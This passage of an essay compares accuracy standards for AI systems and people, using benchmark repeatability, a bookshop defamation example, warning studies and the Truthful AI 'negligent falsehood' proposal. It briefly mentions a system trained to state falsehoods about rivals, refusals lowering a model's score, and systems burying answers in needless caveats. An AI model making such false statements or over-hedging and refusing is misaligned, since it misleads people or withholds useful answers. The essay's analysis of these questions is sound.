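| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try, but by 29 points in the last column. About 4 points of its shortfall there come from refusals to answer. For a company that wants to leave a system unsupervised, the result in the last column matters more than the one in the first.

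People might not do very well on the strictest test either. They got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, but Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to repeat the questions or answer the variants. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading images, so the percentages don't measure how often AI summaries are wrong.

The first three figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are almost identical. When it gets one of these questions wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again, so asking a second time hardly helps. GPT-6 Luna is much less accurate, but its errors vary more from one try to the next. If a thousand people asked GPT-6.2 Astra the same question, nearly all of them would probably get the same answer, whether right or wrong.

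### A thousand people and one system

Suppose a thousand customers want to know whether Harbour Books is honest. They could each ask a different adviser who is wrong 5% of the time, or all ask one AI system that is wrong 2% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. The expected number of wrong answers is 50 with the advisers (1,000 × 5%) and 20 with the system (1,000 × 2%).

Any one customer is better off asking the system than a human adviser, but when the system is wrong, it misleads every customer at once. If the advisers' errors are independent, they will almost always mislead between 30 and 70 of the thousand customers. The system has a 98% chance of misleading nobody and a 2% chance of misleading all thousand.

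Which is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of people misled:

| Harm | Separate advisers | One system | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misled customer wastes a trip to another shop | About 50 wasted trips | 20 on average | The advisers |
| Harbour Books closes if it loses 30 customers | Almost certain | 2% chance | The advisers |
| Harbour Books closes if it loses 200 customers | Practically impossible | 2% chance | The system |

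A shared error isn't always worse than scattered ones. If losing 30 customers would ruin the shop, the advisers will almost certainly ruin it, while the system probably won't. The system is more dangerous when the victim can survive many small losses but not one large one, as in a boycott, a bank run or an election. In an election, scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, but a shared mistake pushes everyone the same way.

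A shared error is also harder to notice. A customer whose adviser is wrong can ask a friend, whose own adviser will be right 95% of the time. If both customers ask the same system and it is wrong, they will agree and feel more confident. But a provider can correct a shared error for everybody at once. If the provider always noticed and fixed the error after the first hundred customers, the expected number misled would fall from 20 to 2.

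The example depends on everyone asking about the same thing. If a thousand people each asked about an unrelated business, the system's errors would mostly be about different businesses, and its lower error rate would be a clear advantage. The advisers may also be less independent than the example assumes, since they could all have read the same mistaken newspaper article.

Using several AI systems only partly restores that independence. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three companies on one set of spatial puzzles, and 15 of them failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined.

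Two of the Swedish women interviewed about mammography worried that an AI system's errors could be catastrophic because they would be systematic, whereas one radiologist could miss only a few cancers in a day. This is a reason for whoever runs the screening programme to look for groups of patients whose cancers the system keeps missing, and perhaps to have a person read some of the scans as well. It doesn't give an individual patient a reason to prefer the radiologist if the AI system misses fewer cancers.

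### Asking more of a machine

Like shared errors, a provider's reach is an argument for a stricter standard. If the colleague spends ten minutes checking her claim about Harbour Books, she protects the four people at her table. Ten minutes spent checking an AI summary with 4,000 readers would protect a thousand times as many people. But some summaries have few readers, even when the search company's total audience is enormous. Perhaps only a dozen people a month look up a small bookshop. Reach therefore justifies more careful checking of answers to popular questions, but not necessarily of every sentence a system generates.

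*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that a stricter rule about what AI systems may state could make up for weaker deterrents against false statements. Laws against such statements often require an intention to deceive, and social disapproval works on people who care about their reputation. Neither deterrent applies easily to software.

The gap in accountability between people and machines is a better argument for making somebody answerable for errors than for requiring any particular error rate. If a system is wrong about one business in a thousand and nobody will correct the mistake, its accuracy about the other 999 doesn't help that business. If the provider corrects errors and compensates the victims, much of the gap has closed, whatever the error rate.

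The most convincing argument for holding AI systems to a stricter standard is that their statements are easier to check. Evans and colleagues point out that a company can record everything an AI system generates and check it automatically, which would be intolerable surveillance if anyone did it to people. It also makes sense to demand more care where care takes less effort. But while a program can compare a summary with the page it cites in seconds, it can't look at a shop's invoices to find out whether the page is correct. Ease of checking therefore supports a stricter standard for faithfulness to sources much more than it supports one for truth.

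### Asking the same, or less

On one view, the accuracy required of an AI system should depend on the harm an error does to the victim, who has no reason to care whether a person or a machine caused it. Harbour Books loses the same order whether the customer got the false claim from a colleague or a computer.

Under a stricter rule for machines, the Copenhagen hospital might have rejected an AI system with a 13% error rate and sent the X-rays to people who err on 10–14% of them. Patients would have been no safer, and radiologists would have had less time for complicated scans. A looser rule for machines would let a company lower its obligations by replacing its staff with software.

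The argument works well for compensation, since two businesses with the same loss should have similar claims. It is weaker for equal error rates, because they can produce very different patterns of harm, as in the example of the thousand customers.

Some people would go further and accept more errors from AI systems because many are free and useful. Users of a free chatbot may reasonably put up with mistakes in return, but Harbour Books never agreed to that exchange. A newspaper still has to avoid printing libels even if it is free.

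A better reason for leniency is that the alternative may be worse. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that a hospital short of radiologists might reasonably accept an AI system that is slightly less accurate than a person. A patient who would otherwise wait months for a diagnosis might well agree. The argument is harder to apply to AI summaries, because the search engine can still show the ordinary links.

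AI summaries can also avoid an error more easily than scans or self-driving cars can. A hospital can't leave a patient undiagnosed, and a self-driving car can't stop in the middle of a junction because it's unsure what to do. An AI summary of ten claims can drop the doubtful one and keep the other nine. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems don't need to know every answer, only to recognise when they don't know one. Customers would lose very little if the summary of Harbour Books left out the sentence about billing fraud.

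### Whether a warning lowers the standard

Providers often warn users that AI can make mistakes, and could argue that anyone who reads on has accepted the risk. In the Walters case, the Georgia court counted such warnings as evidence of care. But a warning reduces harm only if it changes what readers believe or do.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science* (2026), tested this on 508 adults in Germany. Everyone read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, but half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem very slightly less objective, but the difference was below the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings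 were much more strongly related to their existing attitudes to chatbots.

Many people may not have noticed the warning, since 55% failed a question about whether they had seen one. But the warning had no significant effect even among those who answered correctly. The researchers suspect it was too general.

In a second experiment, Greussing and colleagues showed 1,059 people the same answers but attributed them to either a chatbot or a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 5.1 for the chatbot and 5.6 for the scientist. So people did distinguish between the two, even though an explicit warning about a machine had made almost no difference.

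The experiments can't show whether a warning helps people catch mistakes, because all the chatbot's answers were correct. The questions were also about a low-risk topic, and people answered them in 2023 and early 2024, when chatbots were less familiar. Still, if a general warning had worked, it would have lowered trust in correct information.

A general warning therefore shouldn't lower the standard much. At most, it weakens the complaint of a reader who noticed the warning, understood it and could easily have checked the claim. It doesn't help Harbour Books, which isn't the reader and can't protect itself by being careful. A specific warning, such as one that the system may have confused two companies, is different because it changes the claim.

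### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such. This standard is less strict than forbidding every error, but stricter than excusing any error that comes with a warning. Nobody has to prove that the system intended to deceive or that the statement did any damage.

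They prefer this to a standard of honesty, under which a system would only have to state what it believes. It's hard to establish what a system believes, if it believes anything. A company that profits from a false claim about its rivals could also train its system to believe the claim, and the system would then meet the standard.

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to apply their standard. Before release, a *certifier* would test the whole system and decide whether it makes few enough negligent falsehoods. After release, an *adjudicator* would judge individual statements that people challenge. A certifier might approve the summarising system because 99.9% of its claims are acceptable, but an adjudicator could still find the sentence about Harbour Books negligent. The required accuracy would vary by subject, with a stricter requirement for legal information than for television recommendations,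 and would rise as the technology improved. Penalties would increase steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood.

The proposal also assigns responsibility according to who caused the falsehood. The developer is responsible if it built a careless system, and the person or company that deployed the system is responsible if they instructed it to mislead people. If the system had good reason to rely on a source that turned out to be wrong, its statement wasn't negligent and nobody should be penalised for it. The developer would be responsible for the real Harbour Books error, because comparing the names on the linked page would have revealed it. If the law firm had named the wrong company, the system would probably be excused for relying on a normally careful firm.

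Evans and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal, and the most serious is that somebody has to decide what is true. A government could take over the adjudicators and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even honest adjudicators might entrench a mistaken consensus. Evans and colleagues would therefore penalise only obvious falsehoods, and let AI systems express unorthodox views with suitable doubt. A system could suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it added that nearly all scientists disagree. The rules would not restrict human speech.

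If people get much of their news and medical information from AI systems, whoever controls what those systems may state has considerable control over what people read. A narrow accuracy standard reduces this danger but also prevents less harm, since many harmful claims are neither obviously false nor easy to verify.

Another objection is that a strict standard might make useful systems too expensive to bring to market. Evans and colleagues answer that regulators could start with a lenient standard and raise it later, except where errors are so harmful that having no system would be better. Regulators could also inadvertently encourage systems that fill every answer with caveats. Evans and colleagues expect users to reject such systems, though a company that fears a penalty more than losing customers may add the caveats anyway.

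Judging an AI system by what other AI systems could have recognised is also a problem, because this standard would be most lenient on shared errors, which can do the most damage. When 15 of 18 models fail the same puzzle, the failure might look excusable, although most people would find the puzzle easy. It would be better to also consider what a simple check would have found, whether or not any company currently performs it.

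### A standard for each kind of claim

Much of the disagreement about the right standard comes from applying one rule to everything a system generates. An AI summary relays some claims and makes others without any source, and different parties can prevent the errors in each:

| What the summary does | What to require | Who can meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relays a claim from a named source | The source supports the claim, and readers can see which source it is | The provider |
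| | The claim is true | The source |
| Makes a claim with no source | The claim is true, or expresses an appropriate amount of doubt | The provider |
| Either, after someone reports an error | Prompt correction | The provider, and the source if the error began there |

When an AI system relays a claim, its provider should be required to make the summary strictly faithful to the source page, since it can check this automatically before anyone reads the summary. The link should sit beside the claim it supports, and the summary should include any important doubt or denial that appears on the page. The provider usually can't investigate whether the page is true, so the source should be responsible for that. This division of responsibility shouldn't apply if the provider picks a source it has good reason to distrust, such as a satirical programme or an anonymous post by a competitor. Even where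 it does apply, the provider may still be liable under the laws on repeating a libel.

Readers can't trace a claim that has no source, so the provider has to take responsibility for its truth. An AI system can't be perfectly accurate, but it can indicate how likely its claims are to be true. These estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it describes as 80% likely should be true.

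A model's expressions of doubt help readers only if they are more common when the model is wrong than when it is right. Kelly and colleagues looked at questions that models had got wrong and found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't count how often the same models hedged when they were right. If a model also hedged on 39% of its right answers, its hedging wouldn't help readers tell which answers were wrong.

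Expressing doubt also does little to reduce the harm of a serious accusation. The shop could lose nearly as many orders over "Harbour Books may be known for billing fraud" as over the original statement, even if "may" correctly expressed the system's uncertainty. The system should leave out unsourced, damaging claims about named people or businesses.

The standard should still take luck into account. A system that guesses that a shop has step-free access will sometimes be right, and nobody is harmed when it is. But a provider shouldn't be able to defend routine guessing by pointing to the guesses that were right. Certification can detect routine guessing because it covers many claims, while someone judging a single complaint may see only one guess.

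The argument for leniency is much weaker once someone reports an error, because the provider no longer has to find one bad sentence among millions. It may have to investigate, since businesses also complain about true statements that embarrass them. But it can check within minutes whether the linked page mentions the company, and remove the sentence at once if it doesn't.

The provider should act faster when more people are seeing the error. A twenty-day delay exposes another thousand people to the accusation against Harbour Books if fifty see it each day, but only forty if two do. The owner has to identify the sentence and explain the mistake, but she can't be expected to search for her own shop every morning to check whether the accusation has reappeared. Only the provider can keep the system from generating it again in slightly different words.

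If the error began with the source, both the source and the AI summary need correcting. The newspaper that printed 1987 as the year Harbour Books opened should change it to 1978, but that won't help much if the summary keeps using an old copy of the article.
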